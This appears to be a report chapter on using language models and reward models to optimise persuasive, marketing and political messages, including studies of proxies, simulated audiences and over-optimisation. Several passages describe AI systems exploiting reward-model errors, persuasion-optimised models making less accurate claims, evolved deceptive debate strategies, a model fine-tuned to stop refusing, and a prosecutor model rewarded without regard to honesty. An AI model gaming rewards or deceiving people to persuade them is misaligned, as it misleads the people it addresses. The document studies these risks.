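An organisation could ask a few people which message they expect to work, instead of testing messages on thousands of people. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. At Stanford in late 2022, they had GPT-3 models write messages supporting a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. Some participants read a randomly chosen message, while others read one that an earlier participant had picked from five as the most likely to persuade.

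The messages people picked raised support by 0.94 points more than the random ones on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88). The random messages raised support by 3.6 points for the smoking ban and 1.8 for the weapons ban, compared with an unrelated text. If these messages varied as much as the political ads did, relative to their average effect, always picking the best of five would have added about 1.6 points. The people choosing may have achieved more than half of that gain or almost none of it. Each choice took one person a few minutes, so even a weak ability to choose would be worth using.

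The second case compares what people say they like with what they do. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had language models write ads for a newspaper's travel article. Some ads were for everyone, and others addressed men, women, young adults or older adults. The researchers ran the ads on Meta's platforms in the UK and separately asked 200 people from each group which version they preferred.

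Men, women and young adults most often preferred the general ad, but it did no better than the others in a live test with real users. Of the women it reached, 21% engaged with it, compared with 25% to 27% for the other versions, a difference that could be due to chance. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the ad written in a style for their age group. In the live test, 14% of older users engaged with that ad, compared with 19% for the general one, and in the statistical analysis, this style also reduced engagement in their age group.

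But the live test was too small to show that most of the stated preferences were wrong. Each version reached between 482 and 816 people. With 600 people per version and an engagement rate of 22%, the rule of thumb puts the smallest detectable difference at nearly 7 points, which is larger than most of the observed gaps. The version that older adults said they preferred also had the highest engagement rate in their group, at 20%.

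Live engagement is also an imperfect measure of a message, because it depends partly on who sees it. Meta divides the audience between versions, but within each group its software shows the ad to the users it expects to respond. In another experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta choose the audience without restrictions. Men made up 62.7% of the people who saw an ad without text, but 54.4% of those who saw it with text addressed to women. A search that selects on engagement may therefore favour text that gets the ad shown to a more responsive audience, even if the text is no more persuasive.

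### Why selection drifts towards engagement

Publishers get click data just by publishing. Upworthy's pages had about 2.35 billion headline views in 27 months, so 80 minutes of its total traffic would have been enough to tell a 2.0% click rate from a 2.2% one. An opinion survey that can detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations needs 6,400 people per version, which costs $16,000 at $2.50 a person. A second survey, weeks or months later, is needed to find out whether the opinion lasts.

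Even then, a survey may not predict what happens outside it. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* puts the effects of ads in surveys at roughly 100 times their effects in the field. Detecting an effect one hundredth the size takes 10,000 times as many people, so campaigns assume that the ad that wins in a survey will also win in the field. Hewitt and colleagues call this assumption untested for ads, although in other research the messages that did best in surveys also tended to do best on measures of behaviour.

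The charity faces the same problem with donations, because few recipients give. The table uses invented rates to show what it takes to find a 10% relative improvement at each step.

| Reaction | Current rate | Improved rate | Supporters per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the email | 20% | 22% | 6,400 |
| Clicking the link | 2% | 2.2% | 78,400 |
| Donating | 0.5% | 0.55% | 318,400 |

Choosing a line by its open rate takes about a fiftieth as many supporters as choosing by its donation rate, so a charity that cares only about donations may still do better by selecting on opens. Suppose the true rates of its lines vary by 5% of the average for both opens and donations. With 1,000 supporters per line, the correlation between measured and true rates is 0.62 for opens and 0.11 for donations. If true open rates and true donation rates have a correlation of 0.4, selecting on opens gives a correlation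 of 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.25 with the true donation rate, more than twice the 0.11 from selecting on donations. Opens remain the better choice as long as the correlation between the two true rates exceeds about 0.18.

An organisation can therefore drift towards engagement without any bad intentions. Opens are more plentiful than donations, so an organisation that switches to measuring opens can expect faster progress, even towards raising donations, while the two remain linked. But the link may weaken as the search runs out of subject lines that raise both and is left with ones that raise only opens. Open rates would keep improving, so they would not reveal the change.

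Ye and colleagues report that worries about clickbait are leading the news industry to pay more attention to the quality of content and to whether readers stay and return. They suggest time spent on an article as one alternative target for LOLA. Time spent is harder to raise with a misleading headline, but it still measures engagement, and a reader can spend ten minutes on an article without believing any of it.

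The charity could pick each week's winner by open rate and check donations less often. Small gains add up over many rounds, and larger differences take fewer emails to detect. If a year of selection had raised the donation rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the charity could confirm it by sending the original line and the latest winner to about 80,000 supporters each. At its usual 10,000 emails a week, that would take 16 weeks.

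## Models trained on recorded human reactions

After a year of weekly tests, the charity knows the open rates of about 500 subject lines. It can include some of these results in its language model's prompt, and it can also use them to train a reward model, which scores new text by predicting how people will react to it. The charity can then score as many drafts as it likes without sending an email. It can use the scores to rank the language model's drafts, which improves that week's lines, or to train the language model to write drafts that score higher. Training changes every line the model writes from then on, so the results of past selection raise the average change, *m*, in later rounds.

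### From old tests to a score

Raw open rates make poor training data because they also depend on when each line was sent. Comparing texts that competed under the same conditions is safer. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. Facebook advertisers could already run one ad with several human-written texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Meta built about 7 million pairs from texts with at least 2,000 views each, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner.

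The reward model gives each text a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that one text beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises a text's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the model so that recorded winners tend to score higher than losers. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

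These pairs are imperfect experiments because Meta's software looks for the most engaging text while the ad is running, and a text can win partly because of who saw it, as in El Fraihi and colleagues' tests. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) made a looser comparison, using 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets that the same company account had posted within 45 days of each other. The tweet with more likes won, though the day's news could easily affect the result. Most of the language models they tested were barely better than chance at picking the more popular tweet.

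Meta's reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before. As with the Upworthy headlines, this figure understates the model's accuracy, because many of the recorded winners won by chance.

Even a weak selector is useful if it takes up no one's attention. If scores and click-through rates both follow bell curves, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Suppose the charity had a reward model this accurate, and the true open rates of its lines had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The score would be about as informative as testing each line on 80 supporters. Choosing the top-scoring draft would raise the open rate by about 0.34 points with ten drafts and 0.55 with a hundred.

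### Training the writer

Jiang and colleagues used their reward model to train AdLlama, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Meta had already trained this model to imitate curated rewrites of ads, some by people and some by a larger language model. In the next stage, the model rewrote old ads, the reward model scored the results, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring text more likely. For an original ad *x* and a rewrite *y*, this training tries to maximise the average of

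score(*x*, *y*) − *β* × drift − *α* × length(*y*)

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different texts have moved from their starting values. The length penalty offsets the model's tendency to write longer and longer ads. The constants *β* and *α* set the strength of the two penalties.

Training reliably raised the scores, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant despite the penalties. Jiang and colleagues think the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. To decide when to stop, they used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

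From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the model that only imitated curated ads. Both models suggested variations on an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser decided which to run. The advertisers created about 640,000 variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (*p* = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives a gain of about 13%.

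Some of the gain may have come from having more variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations, compared with 16.8 in the other group, although both groups created about the same number of ads. Since Meta's software favours the variations that do best, a larger choice could have raised click-through even if the average text was no better. Because both groups had a language model, the test shows what training on past clicks added to a model that could already write ads, but it doesn't compare guided with blind variation.

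### Later systems at Meta and Baidu

AdLlama was a small model, and Meta has since automated more of the work. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new tools for creating ads, testing them and generating text. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that advertisers would need to supply only context and guidance. If advertisers also stop choosing between suggestions, users' recorded reactions will have more influence on which text runs.

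Lee and colleagues describe a system in which a ranker guides an ordinary language model without retraining it. Meta has used the system for promotional emails and push notifications. The largest test sent 50 versions of an email, ten written by people and 40 by the system, to 5.1 million people. The system wrote the six most-opened versions, and the best of them had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human version. In two smaller tests, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%.

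Some of this advantage may come from the system having written 40 of the 50 versions. If the human and machine versions had been equally good, the top six would all have come from the system about 24% of the time. Even then, the system would have helped, because generating 40 extra versions takes little effort. The test didn't include machine-written versions produced without the ranker, so it doesn't show how much the ranker contributed.

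The ranker was poor at ordering the final 50. The version it ranked first finished 43rd, and the eventual winner was ranked 19th. Only three of its top ten beat the average human version, compared with the four or five expected from a random ten. Its top 30 contained five of the six versions that beat the best human one, but a random 30 would do at least as well about 22% of the time.

The ranker may still have helped earlier in the process. The system's versions had already come top in their own batches, so the obviously weak drafts were gone and the remaining differences were probably harder to predict. Lee and colleagues conclude that the ranker should help produce a broad set of candidates and that a live test should decide the final choice. If Meta had tested only the ranker's top ten alongside the human versions, no machine-written version would have beaten the best human one.

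Baidu, the Chinese search company, trains its ad-writing model on an outcome closer to sales. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, use a reward based on the predicted share of viewers who will click on an ad and then do what the advertiser wants, such as make a purchase. They also reward variety, correct length and format, factual accuracy and relevance, and penalise risky claims. In a live test, the system raised the actual conversion rate by 9.19% over an older production model. A model that only imitated selected ads raised it by 5.25%, so the extra training added about 3.7% on top of that.

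Wang and colleagues also trained versions with fewer rewards. The table compares them at the same point in training. The conversion figures are the reward model's predictions, not live results.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Accuracy, relevance and low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
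| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Accuracy, relevance and risk added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties aimed at specific words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the ads became more alike and less accurate or relevant. Restoring variety, accuracy and relevance removed most of the predicted gain. It is unclear how much of that gain was real, because the less restricted versions may have produced text that the reward model scored too highly. Baidu's results do show that rewarding conversions alone doesn't preserve the other qualities an advertiser wants.

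### Choosing replies in a conversation

A reward model can also choose which of a chatbot's draft replies a user sees. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company wanted more new users to be active 30 days later, but a test of that takes 30 days. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) therefore trained reward models on two immediate reactions: whether the user kept writing, and whether the user asked the chatbot to try again. They left the chatbot itself unchanged, but had it draft four replies each time and showed the user the one with the highest score.

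The researchers tested each reward model on a separate group of new users and compared the results with those of a chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The reward model that increased conversation length the most produced the smallest gain in retention. Chai normally ran the 30-day test only if a new reward model had beaten the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, Chai would not have run the test on the second model in the table, which raised retention twice as much as the first.

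Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured changes of opinion, a broader form of persuasion than keeping someone on an app. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults gave their views on political issues before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

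This method raised the average change of opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The comparison models already had instructions to persuade, so the gain is over prompting alone. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The gain was much smaller with commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, averaging 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from. In the charity's formula, a smaller spread, *s*, also reduces the gain.

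A good instruction could increase persuasion as much as a reward model. Across all the models, asking for facts and evidence increased the effect by 2.29 points compared with asking the model to be as persuasive as possible. The reward model also led the open models to make about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, so the two methods seem to work partly in the same way.

The reward did not depend on accuracy, and the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the open models. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for information, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 405B to invent information, its accuracy fell further and it became no more persuasive. They found some evidence that the errors were a by-product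 of making so many claims.

The reward also measured opinions immediately after the conversation. When the researchers contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. A reward model trained on those later answers might favour different replies, but the researchers would have to wait a month for each new batch of data.

### Imitating successes or comparing them with failures

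A simpler use of past reactions is to train the language model to imitate texts that persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this with about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations. The training increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got the opposite result from imitation. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused some requests to write more persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. In a third stage, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed people's opinions more. This form of preference optimisation learns from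 the pairs without a separate reward model.

In the study, 835 Americans read either neutral texts or arguments from one of four models on ten political issues. On average, the imitation-trained model changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which was not statistically significant. With about 175 people in each group, its true effect could lie between roughly −0.18 and 0.24, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

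The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models that could already argue well in conversation, whereas imitation may have taught Dalmiere and colleagues' model to write an argument instead of a conspiracy website. The pairs in the third stage also came from arguments that the model had just imitated, so it had little new to learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model used a much larger set of reactions, including reactions to conversations that persuaded no one. Because the two studies used different data and models, they don't show whether training the writing model works better than ranking its drafts.

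### New text and old reactions

A reward model is most reliable for text that resembles its training examples. When a writer produces a new kind of appeal, there may be no recorded reactions to anything like it. AdLlama's drift penalty keeps the writer close to familiar text, which makes the scores more reliable but also makes new kinds of appeal less likely.

Lee and colleagues measured how quickly a ranker's scores become less useful as a guide when ads are revised repeatedly. They had a language model revise ads up to three times, guided by one ranker, then scored the results with another ranker trained on separate experiments. The second ranker's average scores implied that a revised ad had about a 59% chance of beating a first draft after one revision, 56% after two and 54% after three. The guiding ranker's scores barely changed, so they gave little indication that the ads were getting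 worse. Meta therefore stops after one revision. The second ranker was only a stand-in for readers, but it could not share errors that came purely from the first ranker's training examples.

The Chinese technology company JD uses predictions in an explicitly evolutionary search. In Zhou, Gao and colleagues' *GCOF* (2024), the system starts from marketing messages that staff have written and treats their keywords as genes. It selects several messages, favouring high scores, then keeps the keywords that successful messages share and varies some of the others. A language model turns the new set of keywords into a message, which joins the population with its own score.

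GPT-4 sees examples and then predicts how well each message will do, and that prediction is the fitness score in this search. Zhou and colleagues used live clicks only to check the results in JD's finance app, where each successive version in two campaigns got a higher click-through rate than the one before. One campaign's final text message added the promise of an immediate withdrawal. They did not compare the messages with ones GPT-4 had written without the keyword search, so it is unknown how much the evolutionary method contributed.

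Retraining can update a reward model, but it takes longer than changing a prompt. AdLlama had only one round of training on old data, and its test lasted ten weeks. In that time, the charity could run ten weekly rounds and show its language model the latest results before each one. A slower cycle can work for Meta because one improved model helps thousands of advertisers at once. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's own ads back into training, which would let it learn from kinds of text that the old ads didn't contain.

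The charity also has far less data. Ten subject lines a week produce 45 pairs, or 2,340 a year, so it would take about 3,000 years to collect as many as Meta. At Chai, each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. On that trend, a reward model trained on fewer than about 26,000 examples would bring no gain, although subject lines may need fewer examples than conversations.

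The charity could instead share a reward model with other charities. Lee and colleagues expect pooled data to make predictions less noisy but possibly less suited to any one charity, and they haven't measured which effect is larger. Sharing could also make appeals more alike, since every charity would choose drafts by the same scores. Wang and colleagues warn that people respond less to an advertisement after seeing the same text repeatedly. If supporters also tired of similar appeals, the reward model would keep giving those appeals high scores until someone retrained it on newer reactions.

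## Simulated audiences in place of people

The charity has too few recorded reactions to train a good reward model, but it can simulate an audience without any. It describes a supporter to a language model, shows the model a subject line and asks whether that person would open the email, and it gets an answer in seconds. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) puts the cost of comparing two web pages with a panel of model votes at about $0.02. One survey participant in the simulated Senate campaign cost $2.50, which would pay for 125 such comparisons.

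The charity could therefore run thousands of rounds before sending any emails. This would greatly increase the adaptation rate per day, but the subject lines would be adapting to the simulation. Supporters would open more emails only to the extent that the simulated reactions match their own.

### How well models forecast experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers of people who saw different texts. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters.

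GPT-4 might have read some of the results in training, but the version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), reports that correlations stayed high for studies not yet published or posted by the model's training cutoff. The sizes of the predicted effects were less reliable. In a commentary, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology says they were around twice the real ones, and notes that the model's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone. He also warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts could still pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

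In a smaller study, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that a model could usually get the direction of an effect right. They used GPT-4o to simulate foreign-policy decisions. The simulation matched the human result in all three experiments on individuals, and got the direction right in five of six comparisons involving groups that discussed the decision.

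Training on past experiments can improve the forecasts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The model's predictions for studies it had not seen came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers.

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Ben Recht (2026) is baffled that anyone considers simulated respondents a good idea. But he distinguishes measuring opinion from forecasting an outcome, and he sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast. A simulated open rate is a forecast, so the charity can judge it by how well it predicts the real open rate.

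### Predicting topics and predicting wording

A model can achieve a high correlation across many experiments and still be poor at comparing similar messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average effect of messages varies across topics with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that messages on the same topic vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that correctly predicted each topic's average, but gave every message on a topic the same score, would reach an overall correlation of 0.89. It would not help a charity that has already chosen its topic find the best wording.

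GPT-4 predicts effects less accurately when messages share a goal. The *Nature* study also covered 15 megastudies, experiments that test many treatments for the same purpose side by side. Correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower in the megastudies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) studied 67 past tests of marketing material at a large online retailer. For each test, they gave a language model the profiles of 1,000 real customers and asked whether each customer would click on the old version and on the new one. The simulation picked the same winner as the real test 70% of the time. Always picking the new version would have matched 57% of the time, and the simulation tended to favour new versions. Repeating the real test would have produced the same winner only 69% of the time,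 so the results were too noisy to show much skill. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation could distinguish good changes from bad ones.

The simulation's average error was several times the size of a typical real effect. In 16 of the tests, a correction based on customers' earlier behaviour reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. But the correction shrinks every predicted effect, so it doesn't change which version ranks first.

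Dooskin used a panel of Gemini 3 Flash votes to judge screenshots from 330 website tests. The new version had won about three-quarters of the tests, so a judge could look accurate by always choosing it. Dooskin corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.14 overall and 0.11 on the tests with statistically significant results, where the confidence interval included zero. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better.

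On the half of the tests with the least divided votes, the panel scored 0.31 against the significant results. A follow-up on new tests gave −0.10 for unanimous verdicts, but only 33 verdicts were unanimous. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells this kind of screening, so it has little reason to understate how well it works.

Models may do better at predicting broad patterns in wording. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), phrasing Upworthy headlines as questions rather than statements lowered the click rate by about 0.12 percentage points. GPT-4o mini correctly predicted a drop, but of only 0.045 points. Statistical corrections raised the predicted drop to at most 0.08 points, still below the real one, so models don't always overestimate effects.

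Missing context can also make a simulation worse. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models that judged arguments without seeing the post being answered were only slightly better than chance at picking the more persuasive argument. Scoring each argument's rhetorical strategies separately improved their choices. The charity's model may similarly lack information about what else is in a supporter's inbox.

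### Why a larger simulated audience may not help

Simulating 10,000 supporters instead of ten would help the charity average out the errors only if the errors were independent. In Dooskin's tests, 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of votes were equally correlated, even a million votes would carry only as much information as about 2.1 independent ones.

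Using different models may not solve the problem either. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, but their kappa with the real outcomes was only about 0.2. Dooskin suggests that the judges had all learned the same folk wisdom about web design. Fifteen human experts also agreed with one another far more than with the results, and scored no better than chance.

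More detailed descriptions of people make simulations of them more accurate in some settings. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites a study in which researchers built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. However, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which such "digital twins" failed to replicate the views of the people they copied.

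Simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). A charity that tested separate appeals for young and old supporters on simulated respondents could overestimate the benefit of tailoring.

### Evolution with a model as the judge

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, built an evolutionary loop in which language models both write and judge the text. One task was writing short stories about a spy and a politician. The system stores the stories in a grid, with a cell for each combination of genre, from romance to horror, and ending, from happy to tragic. In each of 2,000 iterations, it picks a stored story at random and has a model write a similar one. A second model then answers yes or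 no to whether the result is a good story on the topic, and the score is based on the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The same model also assigns the story to a cell. The new story replaces the one in that cell only if it scores higher.

This search found a wider range of high-scoring texts than the alternatives, including one that simply kept the 100 best. Bradley and colleagues then had people rate some of the texts for quality and sort them into categories. They report reasonable agreement between these people and the model. That supports using a model to judge creative writing, but the ratings didn't measure whether the texts persuaded anyone.

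*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* evolves debating strategies to persuade a judge that is also a language model. It starts with 35 strategies in seven families, such as rationality, flattery and deception. Two copies of a language model read a text and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only the debate, not the text. Each strategy has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises or falls with its results. In each of 20 generations, the lower-rated half of each family drops out and a model writes new strategies based on the survivors.

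For comparison, a model wrote the same number of strategies, 385, from fixed examples and without feedback. Both sets went through the same number of debates. The evolved strategies had an average rating of 544, against 412 for the others, which under the Elo formula means winning about 68% of debates. The evolved strategies were also more varied. Working in rounds gave a clear advantage here, whereas simple sampling often did as well in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments on mathematical problems.

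The researchers also reversed selection in one family, keeping the strategies that lost, and that family's ratings fell over time. In an example run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The judge had no access to the text, so it could not directly check an invented fact.

Researchers can also use a simulated audience to train the model that writes the persuasive text. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters to change the opinions of a larger Llama model. Over three rounds of conversation, the small model shifted the larger model's opinion by an average of 0.21 points on a seven-point scale before training and 0.38 after. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, shifted it by 1.27 points without this training.

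The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama receiver by 0.23 points and a Mistral model by 1.48. Cheng and You had 45 people read transcripts and judge the Llama receiver's responses. The readers found the changes in its opinion mostly reasonable in direction and size. This shows that the responses were plausible, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded the readers themselves.

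### When the score rises and the text gets worse

A search that presses hard on a proxy eventually finds text that exploits the proxy's mistakes. The proxy score keeps rising while the text's true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and used those as proxies to choose among a language model's drafts. The true score, as given by the large model, roughly followed

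true score = *d* × (α − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the measure of drift in AdLlama's training. Choosing the best of *n* drafts gives a divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The table uses invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Drafts per choice | *d* | True score (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
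| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

With these values, going from 100 drafts to a million erases more than half of the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models and more training data improved the true score. Their models were small by current standards, so the shape of the curve is more useful than the point where it turned down.

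The earlier formula for the gain per round can't produce such a fall in quality, because it assumes that true quality and the proxy's errors follow bell curves. Under that assumption, lines with higher scores are always better on average, if only slightly. Quality falls when the highest scores come from something people don't value, such as the repeated compliment in Meyerson and colleagues' search for positive sentences.

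Later studies found similar problems with other scorers. Bradley and colleagues report that pre-trained surrogate models were easier to exploit than a language model prompted to judge. Dooskin used automated searches to improve the judge's instructions, but some of the resulting prompts passed their test and still had a kappa of zero across the full collection of website tests.

Checking the winner with a different model catches some of these errors. Cheng and You tested their trained writer on two receivers that were not used in its training, and it was still more persuasive than the untrained one. It had learned more than the quirks of one model. But this check misses errors that all the models share, so the charity still needs to test on supporters.

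### Screening 1,000 lines and testing ten

The charity can have a simulated audience score 1,000 new lines, then send each of the ten highest-scoring lines to 1,000 supporters. In this illustrative calculation, the new lines are on average as good as the current one, their true open rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the correlation between simulated scores and true open rates is *ρ*. The ten selected lines have simulated scores averaging 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so their true open rates average about 2.65 × *ρ* percentage points above the mean. Choosing among them based on the test with supporters adds a further gain, but this gain shrinks as *ρ* rises because the ten lines' true open rates become more alike.

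| Correlation, *ρ* | Gain from sending the simulation's favourite | Gain from screening, then testing ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

The 0.95 in the top row is the gain from testing ten unscreened lines. If *ρ* is below about 0.29, the charity would do better to test ten random drafts on supporters than to rely on the simulation alone. At *ρ* = 0.8, the test on supporters no longer adds anything. If the simulation tended to rank lines higher when supporters liked them less, screening would do harm, and a correlation of −0.2 would reduce the gain to 0.40.

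For similar messages, the evidence suggests a correlation near the low end of the table. In evenly matched pairs, a kappa of 0.14 would mean picking the winner 57% of the time, which is the same accuracy as Meta's reward model and equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Screening is still worth doing, because at *ρ* = 0.2 it raises the expected gain from 0.95 to 1.46 points. Without screening, the charity would have to test about 65 lines on supporters each week, instead of ten, to get that gain. If judging a subject line cost as little as judging a web page, screening 1,000 of them would cost $20.

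These gains apply when the charity screens the model's ordinary drafts once. If it first evolved its lines against the simulation for 20 rounds, *ρ* would probably fall, because more of the lines would score well due to the simulation's errors. Lee and colleagues' ad ranker became less useful after a single revision.

The charity can't easily measure *ρ* from the ten surviving drafts, because their simulated scores are all high. A correlation of 0.4 across all the drafts would shrink to about 0.13 among these ten, and noise in the measured open rates would reduce it to about 0.08. The charity might wrongly conclude that the simulation was worthless. To avoid this, it could add a few randomly chosen drafts to each week's test and build up a fair comparison over several months.

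The charity could also combine simulated and real reactions instead of using the simulation only as a filter. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated respondents unreliable as replacements for people, but show when their answers can make estimates from human data more precise. One method uses many simulated answers to estimate how differently people react to two texts, then corrects the estimate by the simulation's average error for people who also answered for themselves. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved estimates from a human sample in which some groups were overrepresented. Because the correction comes from human answers, the charity would still need real reactions to each line it wanted to estimate this way.

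## Whether faster selection favours deception and manipulation

Open rates don't measure deception, so a search that selects on them keeps subject lines that get emails opened, whether honest or misleading. If both kinds get emails opened, the search tends to keep whichever kind the language model finds more easily.

Stronger selection can then produce more deception even if the model doesn't write more of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one draft in 20 is misleading. Misleading drafts have an average open rate 1 percentage point higher than the others, and the true open rates within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. The charity measures every draft's open rate exactly and keeps the draft with the highest.

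| Drafts compared (illustrative) | Chance that the winner is misleading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

The next round starts from the winner, so a misleading winner also makes later drafts more likely to mislead. But if misleading drafts got no more opens than honest ones, the chance of a misleading winner would stay at 5% however many drafts the charity compared. The argument therefore depends on whether deception works better than honest persuasion, and on how easily a model finds misleading drafts that work.

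### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They turned 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into a game. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror reports a probability that the defendant is guilty. Because the list is fixed, a checker can tell when the prosecutor invents evidence, which is much harder in an open-ended debate.

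The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors. They trained the models for 100 steps on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. The reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prompt included an instruction to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

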